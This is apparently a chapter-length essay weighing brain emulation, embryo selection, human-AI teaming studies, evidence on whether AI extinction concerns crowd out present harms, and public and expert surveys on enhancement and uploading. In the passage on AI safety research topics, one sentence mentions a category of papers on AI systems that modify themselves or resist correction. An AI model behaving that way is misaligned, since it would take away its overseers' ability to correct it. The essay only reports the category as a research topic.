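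Researchers have mapped only fragments of larger animals' brains. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about half a billion connections. The team had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of the same neurons while the mouse watched films. Those recordings matter because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection works or how the neurons change with experience.

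The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published their wiring in 1986. Forty years later, no simulation reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour.

Simulating the fly has gone somewhat better. Shiu and colleagues (2024) modeled most of a fly's brain, using neurons that all obeyed the same simple equations and differed only in their connections. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed also became active. Roughly nine in ten of the predictions they could check matched experiments on real flies. However, the model left out hormones and learning, and the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming. The results are good evidence that wiring explains some reflexes, but nobody has shown that a simulated fly keeps a particular fly's memories.

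Computing power is no longer the only limit on brain simulation. In 2025 a team using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku simulated nearly ten million neurons of mouse cortex. Someone who hopes to survive by uploading would need a copy of her own brain, but the team generated much of the wiring from statistics about mice in general, so the simulation wasn't a copy of any individual mouse's cortex.

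In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) assess several ways neuroscience might make AI safer. They think biologically detailed brain simulation is probably many years away and would use computing power very inefficiently. They warn that a replica might behave in unintended ways if its makers got physical details wrong. Even an accurate copy would keep human faults, and choosing an exemplary person to copy would raise hard questions about values.

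Mineault and colleagues would rather copy particular strengths of the brain than a whole mind. Researchers could build models of the visual system, for example, and try to give AI the brain's resistance to misleading images. They could also train AI partly on recordings of brain activity, or use methods from neuroscience to examine what happens inside an AI system. None of this requires people to merge with AI, and it could help if AI arrives long before uploading. Mineault and colleagues describe many of the proposals as embryonic, though, so their roadmap is mainly a case for doing the research.

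### Choosing among embryos

Genetic selection is closer to ordinary medicine. Parents who use IVF can have several embryos tested, and companies add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict each future child's intelligence. On average, choosing the embryo with the highest score gains

*i* × *r* × *s*

Choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ gives an expected gain of *i* × *r* × *s* IQ points over choosing at random. The standard deviation of IQ among siblings, *s*, is about 11 points, and *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual differences among them. The factor *i* rises with the number of embryos, from about 1.16 for five to about 1.54 for ten.

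The expected gain is about 2.6 points with five embryos and an *r* of 0.2, rising to 6.8 points with ten embryos and an *r* of 0.4. Published estimates fall in a similar range. Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores available to them. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that the company Heliospect was privately offering parents a gain of more than six points.

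For a particular family, the result depends mostly on luck. With a gain of 2.6 points, the chosen child would have only about a 56 percent chance of outscoring a sibling picked at random. Karavani and colleagues tested the method in 28 large families using height, which is easier to predict than intelligence. The child with the highest genetic score was the tallest in only seven families.

No IQ results appear to have been published for children selected in this way, so the gains remain predictions. The gains also depend on ancestry, because most of the genetic data comes from people of European descent and the scores work less well for everyone else. A score may partly reflect the homes that parents with certain genes provide, in which case it exaggerates the difference between two embryos that would grow up in the same home.

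Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated that, with nearly perfect prediction, selecting the best of ten embryos might add about 11.5 IQ points, and selecting the best of a hundred about 18.8. IVF rarely produces close to a hundred embryos, so the larger gain would require making eggs from other cells. Selection can now add only a few points, far too few to produce the much smarter alignment researchers that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for.

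### Working with AI without an implant

Experiments on how well people work with AI are the closest we have to a test of merging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. The researchers expressed the differences as an effect size, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

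People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (effect size 0.64). But on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (effect size −0.23).

The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the two together did better than either alone, with an effect size of 0.46 over the person alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of −0.54. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

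A person working with a more accurate AI could in principle match its accuracy by accepting all its answers. She loses accuracy when she overrules correct ones. People who know the subject better than the AI does seem to judge better when to trust it.

The results also varied by type of task. Combinations did worse than the better partner when deciding something, such as a diagnosis, but somewhat better when creating something, such as a piece of writing. However, only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

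These experiments are all dated, because AI has improved greatly since 2023. Later results are mixed. In an experiment at Procter & Gamble that Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported in 2025, 776 employees worked on ideas for new products. Individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it, which fits the more hopeful results for creative work.

Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. On their own, the AI models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, and did no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some users left out important symptoms, and others didn't adopt a correct suggestion from the model.

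METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested 16 experienced programmers in early 2025 on 246 tasks from their own projects. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. In a follow-up it described in February 2026, METR found signs of a speed-up, but the estimates were uncertain. Some programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, so METR probably missed many of the people who gained most from it.

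None of these studies used the strongest systems of late 2026. As AI improves, it will probably become better than unaided people at more tasks. If the pattern in the older experiments holds, people will then add less and may often make results worse by interfering. But the pattern may not hold, because people could learn to get better results by leaving more of the thinking to the AI and focusing on choosing goals.

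An implant could fix some of these problems. A device that registered a patient's pain directly might supply the symptom she forgot to type. An implant would do much less for the person judging hotel reviews, who could already see the AI's answer but didn't know whether to believe it.

No experiment can settle what unbuilt devices will do. Trials in paralysed people test whether electrodes can read attempted movements, not whether artificial tissue could improve someone's reasoning. The people in the team experiments also had little time to get used to their AI. Someone who grew up with an implant might learn when it was reliable, much as people learn when to trust their own memory. But people learn that by finding out when they were wrong, and someone with an implant far more intelligent than she was might rarely notice its mistakes.

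## Whether long-run concerns draw attention and money from present harms

People who accuse transhumanists and longtermists of neglecting present suffering usually make a factual claim as well as a moral one. They believe the time, money and attention now spent on extinction risk or posthumans would otherwise go to people who need help today. Economists call this crowding out. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made this complaint when it urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, although it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

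The claim that long-run concerns draw attention and money from present harms is surprisingly hard to prove, even though it sounds obvious because both resources are limited.

### A bigger budget and a smaller share

Suppose a group of donors gives $100 million in a year, with $80 million for health in poor countries and $20 million for AI safety. A few years later the group gives $200 million, with $110 million for health and $90 million for AI safety. Health's share drops from 80 to 55 percent, although health charities receive $30 million more.

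Whether AI safety has taken anything from health depends on what the donors would have done if they had never heard of it:

- They might have given $200 million anyway and kept the old proportions. Health would then have received $160 million, so AI safety has cost it $50 million.
- The extra money for AI safety might have come from people who care about nothing else. Health would have received the same $110 million without them.
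- AI safety might have attracted new donors who then gave to health as well. Without them, health might have received only $95 million, so it has gained $15 million.

The accounts look the same in all three cases, so a falling share doesn't prove crowding out. Crowding out can also happen while the total rises, since health charities can receive $30 million more than before but $50 million less than they would have otherwise.

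To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to compare donors who met the arguments for AI safety with similar donors who didn't. A donation website could show those arguments to a random half of its visitors, then track everyone's gifts to malaria charities for several years. If a foundation unexpectedly inherited money that it could spend only on AI, and its health grants then fell while those of similar foundations didn't, that would also be good evidence of displacement. There seems to be no published study of this kind on donors, but researchers have run a similar test on ordinary readers.

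### Five headlines about extinction

The largest test of whether fear of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

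Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about harms that AI is already causing, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in how dramatic they were.

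Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions. The table gives the average effect of reading the extinction headlines.

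| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction headlines distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative, but five of the six are positive. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for results that would look impressive by luck alone. After the correction, the clear effects were that reading about extinction made people take it more seriously in both experiments (the top row) and made them slightly more worried about present harms in the February experiment.

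The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction. This fall deserves attention because a person could easily still believe that biased hiring software exists but come to think it matters less. However, when Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in June, they found a small rise that was indistinguishable from zero. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a small distraction from present harms even if it were real.

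The paper's title claims a little more than these numbers support. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They gave the two about the same score for impact, which is odd, since existential harms could mean the end of humanity. Perhaps many participants didn't picture that outcome, or perhaps a scale that stops at ten can't show the difference.

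Separate ratings also don't make people choose between concerns. Someone can give both job losses and extinction a nine, but a minister with time for only one meeting has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings and asked people whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they based their test of distraction on separate ratings. They also asked their questions right after people had read five headlines, whereas critics worry about the effect of years of books, conferences and news coverage.

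### The message that came last

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that asked people to choose between messages about AI. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw short messages, four at a time, and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. The 18 messages included three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The aim was to find out which messages would get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician.

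Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score. According to the abstract, they did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results they were second from bottom in some groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

These results don't show that people simply prefer present problems to future ones, because messages about inequality also did badly, worse than those about weapons of mass destruction. The order may also depend on the wording. One story about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and with only three messages on each theme, a better writer might have changed the result. The method compares messages only with each other, so a message can come last and still persuade many people.

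The survey makes crowding out less plausible among the general public, because warnings that don't move most people are unlikely to have displaced their concerns about jobs and children. It didn't measure crowding out, though, since nobody compared people who had seen the extinction messages with people who hadn't. Trippenbach and colleagues add that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after leading researchers and executives signed a well-publicised statement about the danger in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until August 2025, when news stories about suicides linked to chatbots caused them to rise.

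Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy organisations and take the risk of extinction seriously. They recommend campaigning about jobs and children because this could create public demand for laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. If other campaigners follow their advice, worry about extinction will increase the attention that present harms get. It is less certain that this attention will help the people harmed, because a campaign could use a grieving family to win support for a law that does nothing about chatbots for teenagers.

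The participants in these studies were members of the public, but critics worry mostly about the much smaller number of people who control money, laws and research. Officials could change their agendas even if public opinion stayed the same. They also hear from lobbyists and advisers for years, so an experiment with five headlines is a poor guide to how they will behave.

### Where effective altruists' money goes

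Records of giving exist for some of the people with power. The largest funder in effective altruism is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. GiveWell, another large organisation, looks for charities that save or improve lives cheaply in poor countries and directs donations to them.

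*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) has the most complete recent figures. Moore works for Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, and he collected data from most of the more than 70 organisations that raise or distribute money for these charities. Their giving rose from about $1.2 billion in 2024 to about $2 billion in 2025. The table combines these totals with Moore's estimates of each cause's share. He made these rough estimates with help from the AI model Claude, so the dollar amounts are approximate.

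| Funder, 2025 | Total | Global health | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | $350 million (35%) | $500 million (50%) | $100 million (10%) | no separate figure |
| GiveWell, without Coefficient's money | $490 million | $490 million (100%) | none | none | none |
| All others | $490 million | $200 million (40%) | $100 million (20%) | $50 million (10%) | $100 million (20%) |
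| Everyone | $2 billion | $1 billion (50%) | $600 million (30%) | $200 million (10%) | $100 million (5%) |

Health still gets the most money. Work on catastrophic risks, which include engineered pandemics as well as AI, received about 20 percent of the total in 2024, or $240 million, and its funding more than doubled the next year. All other causes together received about $960 million in 2024, while health alone received about $1 billion in 2025. Unless the estimates are badly wrong, funding for health also rose in 2025.

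Critics could reasonably point out that donations don't help anyone until they are spent. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell raised $616 million in the year to January 2026, 49 percent more than the year before, but directed $427 million to programmes, only 8 percent more. The rest should reach people later, and GiveWell expects to make close to $1 billion in grants in 2026, or more. But by the end of 2025 the rise in donations had made less difference than Moore's totals suggest.

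The boom may also have had little to do with effective altruists' interest in AI. It came in the year governments abruptly cut foreign aid, and GiveWell spent $53 million on 25 grants to deal directly with the consequences. Moore says he doesn't know how much the cuts encouraged people to donate. If the cuts caused most of the increase, health giving would have risen regardless of AI safety, and might have risen more without it.

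### The largest funder

Moore estimates that, outside Coefficient Giving, the share of funding for catastrophic risks fell from about 20 percent to about 10, while the share for health rose from 60 to 70. Catastrophic risks got roughly $100 million in both years, but total funding grew, so the change in shares alone doesn't show that one cause took money from the other.

If crowding out is happening anywhere in these records, it is most likely at Coefficient Giving. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its grants for technical AI safety grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its total giving also rose, from about $650 million a year between 2022 and 2024 to about $1 billion in 2025, but its support for the programmes that GiveWell recommends stayed at $100 million a year from 2023 to 2025.

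An innocent explanation for the flat period is that Coefficient Giving announced in October 2023 that it would give GiveWell's programmes $300 million over three years, and then did so. It also funds health work that GiveWell doesn't choose. The letter links to an announcement of $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, so the flat period has ended.

But the chief executive, Alexander Berger, also writes that his organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". By worldviews he means different moral outlooks, such as longtermism. If an organisation has a fixed sum to spend in a year, spending more on AI safety leaves less for other causes. Berger's statement is the most direct evidence for the critics' claim in these records.

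The amount of money available isn't really fixed. Berger says that Moskovitz and Tuna are eager to give faster, that donations from other people more than doubled to over $200 million in 2025, and that nearly every fund has a larger budget in 2026. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the organisation is on track to give away $2 billion this year. Some of its newer donors may have come because of AI. AI safety has brought money to health if those donors also pay for vaccines, but it has taken money away if Moskovitz and Tuna would otherwise have spent the same fortune on vaccines. Both could be true, and no published figure separates the two effects.

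Some of the money spent on long-run concerns almost certainly wouldn't have gone to malaria nets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million in grants to 89 organisations in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86 percent of it, or about $29 million, was for work on AI. People who give through such a fund probably chose it because they were already worried about human survival. Both this explanation and the claim that they would otherwise have given to the poor are guesses about their motives.

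### How a squeeze appeared and disappeared

Incomplete records make it harder to tell whether long-run concerns draw money from present harms. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco compiled several years of grants and at first concluded that global health was losing funding in 2025 to AI and other long-term causes. Jacco had estimated GiveWell's grants for the year by doubling those from the first half.

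Readers quickly found problems. One pointed out that GiveWell expected to make about $350 million in grants that year, $155 million more than Jacco's estimate. Another noticed that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Jacco added better data and withdrew some of the original observations. In the new version, GiveWell was roughly steady, while effective altruists' total funding was growing.

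Even the new version doesn't show what would have happened to health funding without the spending on AI. In a comment, Jacco described the extra money for AI as "additional / at the expense of" causes other than long-term risk. "Additional" and "at the expense of" are opposite conclusions, and a spreadsheet of grants can't show which is correct.

Conversely, GiveWell's record year doesn't prove that longtermism does no harm, because the money might have come from people who were upset about aid cuts and have never heard of longtermism.

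### Money for enhancement

Many people who work on AI safety have no wish to become posthuman, but critics often treat money for AI safety as money for transhumanism. Moore's breakdown of giving has no category for human enhancement. Any grants for it would have to be in the 5 percent he couldn't easily classify, or counted under another cause.

Enhancement gets much of its money from investors. The $252 million that Merge Labs raised in its first round was more than Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in all of 2025. But the investors were buying part of a company they hoped would become valuable. Without Merge Labs, they would most likely have invested in another company, and few would have given the money to a malaria charity.

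It would be fairer to ask whether enhancement companies take neurosurgeons and engineers away from ordinary medicine. As long as their implants go to paralysed patients, the work is ordinary medicine. That would change if they began selling to healthy people while hospitals were short of surgeons. A critic who adds investments in brain implants to donations for AI safety gets a large total by combining money from different people with different reasons for spending it, and spending less on one wouldn't free the other for the poor.

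### What AI safety researchers study

Researchers' time is limited too, so work on far-off dangers could displace work on present ones. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what AI safety papers are about. They searched two large academic databases, added papers they found through influential publications in the field, and narrowed nearly 2,800 candidates to 383.

They sorted the papers by the kind of danger each addressed. The largest group was about noise and outliers, for example how to stop an image classifier from failing when a picture is blurred or its training data is mislabelled. The next largest was about monitoring, which includes finding out why a system made a decision. The smallest of the eight groups was about undesirable behaviour, such as AI systems that modify themselves or resist correction, and it included the few papers about extinction.

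These results show that a lot of respectable work under the name of safety helps with systems people already use, but they are less useful for judging the movement critics have in mind. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. They left out forums such as LessWrong and most papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, and people who fear extinction publish much of their work in those places. The search also ended in November 2023, before much of the recent growth in AI safety funding.

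A paper's topic also doesn't show why someone wrote it. A researcher who fears superintelligence may spend three years studying blurred pictures because she can run experiments on them today. Her results help a hospital with a faulty scanner just as much as if she had been thinking about hospitals.

### Safety and ethics as separate camps

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) compared AI safety with AI ethics, the field that studies matters such as bias, accountability and unfair decisions. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 were mixed.

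Ethics papers were therefore slightly more common, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety has taken over. The balance depends on the choice of conferences. Two specialised conferences on AI and society published nearly 1,500 papers in total, while the one on secure and trustworthy systems published only 130. But ethics and safety together made up just 6 percent of all papers at the 12 venues. Safety researchers had far more potential recruits outside ethics than inside it, so either field could grow a great deal without shrinking the other.

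Roytburg and Miller also found that safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with people on their own side. In their network of co-authors, 83.1 percent of the links joined people in the same group. The network was more divided than chance would explain, which they tested by shuffling the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors and by rewiring the links at random.

The division is probably not as deep as the 83.1 percent figure implies. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 percent had published on both subjects, 27 percent only on safety and 22 percent only on ethics. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author could not have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. The network still contains links between the two sides, so Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some of the mixed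 authors to one side or the other. Someone who wrote three papers on deception by AI and one on racial bias may therefore appear simply as a safety researcher.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between AI safety and AI ethics depends on a few well-connected people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 53 percent. Most of the pattern therefore comes from a few senior people who write papers with many others, whatever the subject. Roytburg and Miller's measure of distance is better evidence of a gap. It shows that 16.9 percent of safety and ethics authors could reach each other in five steps through the network, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random.

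None of this shows that either field takes anything from the other. Two groups may avoid each other because they compete for the same grants, or because they have separate grants and no reason to meet. Roytburg and Miller think that disagreement over distraction may be one cause of the separation, and they deliberately don't try to settle who is right. Whether safety displaces ethics depends on what safety researchers would have done otherwise. Some might have studied bias, but many would probably have taken company jobs making AI faster.

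### How much could be at stake

In the experiments, people who read about extinction went on worrying about bias and jobs. In the records, donations for health rose in the same year that donors gave far more to prevent catastrophes. Concern is therefore unlikely to be a fixed quantity, where any increase for the future means an equal loss for the present. But the experiments, which had a proper comparison group, tested people with little power over budgets or laws. The records cover people with real power over money, and nobody knows what those people would have done otherwise.

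The gap in the evidence could matter a lot. GiveWell expects the programmes that it funded in 2025 to save about 86,000 lives, which works out at roughly $5,000 each. If all of the $500 million that Coefficient Giving spent on catastrophic risks would have gone to equally good health programmes, crowding out cost about 100,000 lives in that one year. If the money would have stayed in the bank or gone to other causes, it cost none. The true number is probably well below 100,000, since GiveWell had already raised more than it managed to direct and might have struggled to use another half a billion dollars as well. But even a tenth of that number would be 10,000 people. (The comparison leaves out whatever the money did to make a catastrophe less likely.)

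A better test may soon be possible. Smith cites an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable wealth, enough for about $40 billion of giving a year. Many of the new donors will have worked on AI, and some will have strong views about its dangers. Researchers could ask them now how they plan to divide their money, then compare the later giving of those who receive a lot of advice about AI risk with that of similar donors who receive little. Donors choose their advisers, so the experiment would be imperfect, but it would be much better than comparing shares of a total.

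The claim that long-run concerns draw lawmakers' attention from present harms is almost entirely untested. Researchers could check whether committees that held hearings on extinction later held fewer on discrimination or fraud than similar committees elsewhere. The comparison would need care, because an unrelated scandal can also fill a committee's calendar for a year.

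## What the public, specialists and effective altruists say they want

Surveys are a better guide to people's preferences than records of giving, which show only where money went. They also help to test two common criticisms: that hardly anyone outside a small circle shares transhumanist values, and that effective altruists have abandoned people who need help now.

### Brain chips for patients and for everyone else

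Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) describes American opinion before brain implants were widely known. According to SF Magazine's *The Gradual Acceptance of AI*, Pew surveyed 10,260 adults in the first week of November 2021, more than two years before Neuralink's first human implant. Only 37 percent had heard anything about using brain chips to improve thinking.

Pew asked whether widespread use of chips that help people process information faster and more accurately would be good or bad for society, and far more people said bad than good. Asked whether they would want such a chip themselves, 78 percent said no and 20 percent said yes. Opinions about other uses of chips were very different.

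| Use of a brain chip | In favour | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping paralysed people move | 77% | 8% | 14% |
| Turning thoughts into text | 32% | 34% | 32% |
| Searching the internet by thought | 25% | 42% | 31% |
| Processing information faster (good or bad idea for society) | 13% | 56% | 31% |

Sixty-four percent favoured chips to treat age-related mental decline. Every use involves a chip in the brain, so people evidently care a lot about what it is for. The question about turning thoughts into text didn't mention a patient. If Pew had described a man who had lost his speech to ALS, support would probably have been much higher.

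Americans didn't oppose all enhancement. In Pew's overview, reprinted by EU Reporter, 33 percent thought robotic exoskeletons that would make manual workers stronger were a good idea, and 24 percent thought they were a bad one. People seem more wary of technology that alters the mind than of technology that adds physical strength. Mass General Brigham's *Study into perceptions about technological treatments for brain conditions* describes a similar pattern within medicine. Its 1,052 American participants found treatments for movement problems more acceptable than treatments for mood, which they thought more likely to change who someone is.

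Majorities in the Pew survey expected brain chips to make people more productive (62 percent) and to lead to new ideas and solutions (59 percent). But only 24 percent thought people would make better decisions, and 31 percent expected worse ones. This is a problem for anyone promoting merging as a safety measure, because supervising a powerful AI requires good judgement more than speed. Six in ten also thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became common, and 57 percent expected a wider gap between rich and poor.

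Better engineering might win over some of these people. Chips would be more acceptable to 59 percent if users could turn the effects on and off, and to 53 percent if the chips didn't require surgery. Merge Labs and Conduit both hope to avoid putting electrodes in the brain. An off switch is harder to reconcile with the most ambitious kinds of merger, because someone who relied on a device for most of her thinking might not be able to manage without it.

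Among very religious Americans, 81 percent said that these chips would be "meddling with nature", compared with half of the least religious. Sixty-one percent of atheists thought the chips would be no different from other ways humans try to better themselves. People who believe in a soul or an afterlife, and who feel that their lives matter, are the least likely to approve of uploading, while people who fear death more tend to approve of it more.

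### Support for banning enhanced humans

The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies moral concern for animals and AI, has asked people directly about bans. Its paper *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) mainly covers how people see AI systems that appear to reason or have emotions, but it also includes questions about merging.

The *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* polled 1,232 Americans in November and December 2021 and found that 63 percent supported a ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans" and 65 percent a ban on "robot-human hybrids". *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that by 2023 those figures had risen to 71 and 72 percent, and that 59 percent opposed uploading human minds to computers. Chance would not easily explain increases this large in samples of this size. ChatGPT appeared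 between the two surveys and may have made people more wary, but the figures don't show why opinion changed.

In late 2021, 63 percent of people in a Sentience Institute survey apparently wanted to ban AI-enhanced humans, while 56 percent in a Pew survey thought brain chips were a bad idea. The two questions probably measured different opinions. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and nearly a third did. The Sentience Institute asked people whether they agreed with statements, and people tend to agree with statements put to them. "AI-enhanced human" is also vague and may bring films to mind. It arguably covers a paralysed man who speaks through an implant with the help of a language model, but probably few of these respondents wanted to take away his implant.

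In the 2023 survey, 49 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and only 2.5 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Musk argues that humans must merge with AI to keep up with it. Many people would presumably rather slow AI down than have surgery to keep pace.

YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) has more recent figures on what worries people, though its published results include no question about implants or merging. Of 2,177 American citizens surveyed in February and March 2026, 14 percent were very concerned that a technology would end the human race, and another 26 percent were somewhat concerned. Far more were very concerned about technology's effects on misinformation (63 percent) and personal privacy (54 percent). More were also very concerned about its effects on discrimination (26 percent), which was near the bottom of the list.

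The public therefore seems closer to the critics of longtermism about which dangers feel pressing, which fits the poor showing of extinction messages in Trippenbach and colleagues' survey. But 40 percent is a lot of people to be at least somewhat worried about human extinction. (YouGov asked about any technology, so some of them may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.)

### What philosophers think happens to an upload

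The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers, who are used to thinking about personal identity, whether uploading, described as a brain "replaced by digital emulation", meant survival or death. The organisers, who included Chalmers, invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey in October and November 2020. About 1,000 answered the question on uploading. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer to this and four related questions.

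| Question | First answer | Second answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | Survival: 27.5% | Death: 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Teletransporter that uses new matter | Survival: 35.2% | Death: 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Would you choose immortality? | Yes: 44.9% | No: 41.3% | 13.6% |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible: 64.2% | Impermissible: 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Can the mind extend beyond the brain and body? | Yes: 51.3% | No: 37.1% | 11.8% |

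Philosophers were more willing to say that someone survives teletransportation than uploading. Both procedures replace the original brain, but the teletransporter produces another biological one. Some philosophers may therefore object to running a mind on a computer, and not only to copying it, perhaps because they doubt that the upload would be conscious. When asked which kinds of beings include some that are conscious, 39 percent accepted future AI systems and 27 percent rejected them.

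The same doubts might explain why far fewer philosophers said that uploading was survival than held a psychological view of personal identity. That view was the most popular, with 44 percent, and it implies that an upload with the right memories and character should be the original person. But someone can hold it and still think an emulation would have no psychology at all.

The word "replaced" could mean a gradual or a sudden change. Chalmers is much more confident about gradual replacement, so a philosopher who agreed with him might have answered either way.

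The last row concerns the idea that a notebook or phone can literally be part of someone's mind. If the slim majority is right, an AI linked to a brain could count as part of the person. That would help the case for implants, though it wouldn't show that the person controlled the AI.

People who like the idea of uploading give different answers. *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* covers people interested in cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Of this group, 43 percent said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. The result doesn't represent the public, but it shows that some people already apply Parfit's view of survival to their own futures.

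### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain contains

An upload is useful only if the scan captures the person's memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They asked participants to imagine an animal's brain perfectly preserved by fixing the tissue with chemicals and then storing it at very low temperature. The median estimate was a 41 percent chance that such a brain would retain enough information to decode, in theory, at least some long-term memories.

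They then asked about the chance of emulating a whole brain accurately enough to match the original's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40 percent if scientists had activity recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 percent if they also had recordings from the brain cells of the animal being emulated. Someone who wants to be uploaded might therefore be better off having her brain activity recorded while she is alive, although nobody can yet make recordings that detailed across a whole human brain.

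*According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying*, a later account of the survey, attributes the 40 percent estimate to "the typical respondent". This is misleading, because 40 percent is the median, and the answers about decoding memories had one peak near 10 percent and another near 75. Seven in ten participants agreed that memories are stored mainly in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, but they disagreed about how much fine detail a scan would need to capture.

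The neuroscientists' median predictions for when each kind of emulation would have even odds of existing were around 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects human-level AI by 2050, if it comes this century. On these dates, human uploads would come about 75 years too late for anyone hoping to have them before powerful AI. The neuroscientists may not have allowed for AI speeding up their field, but that wouldn't help someone who wanted the uploads first.

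The sample in Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey is also a weakness. Only 12 percent of the memory specialists and 7 percent of the other neuroscientists they reached took part, and about a quarter of those didn't finish. One of the three researchers works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preserving people. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it shouldn't have attracted uploading enthusiasts in particular.

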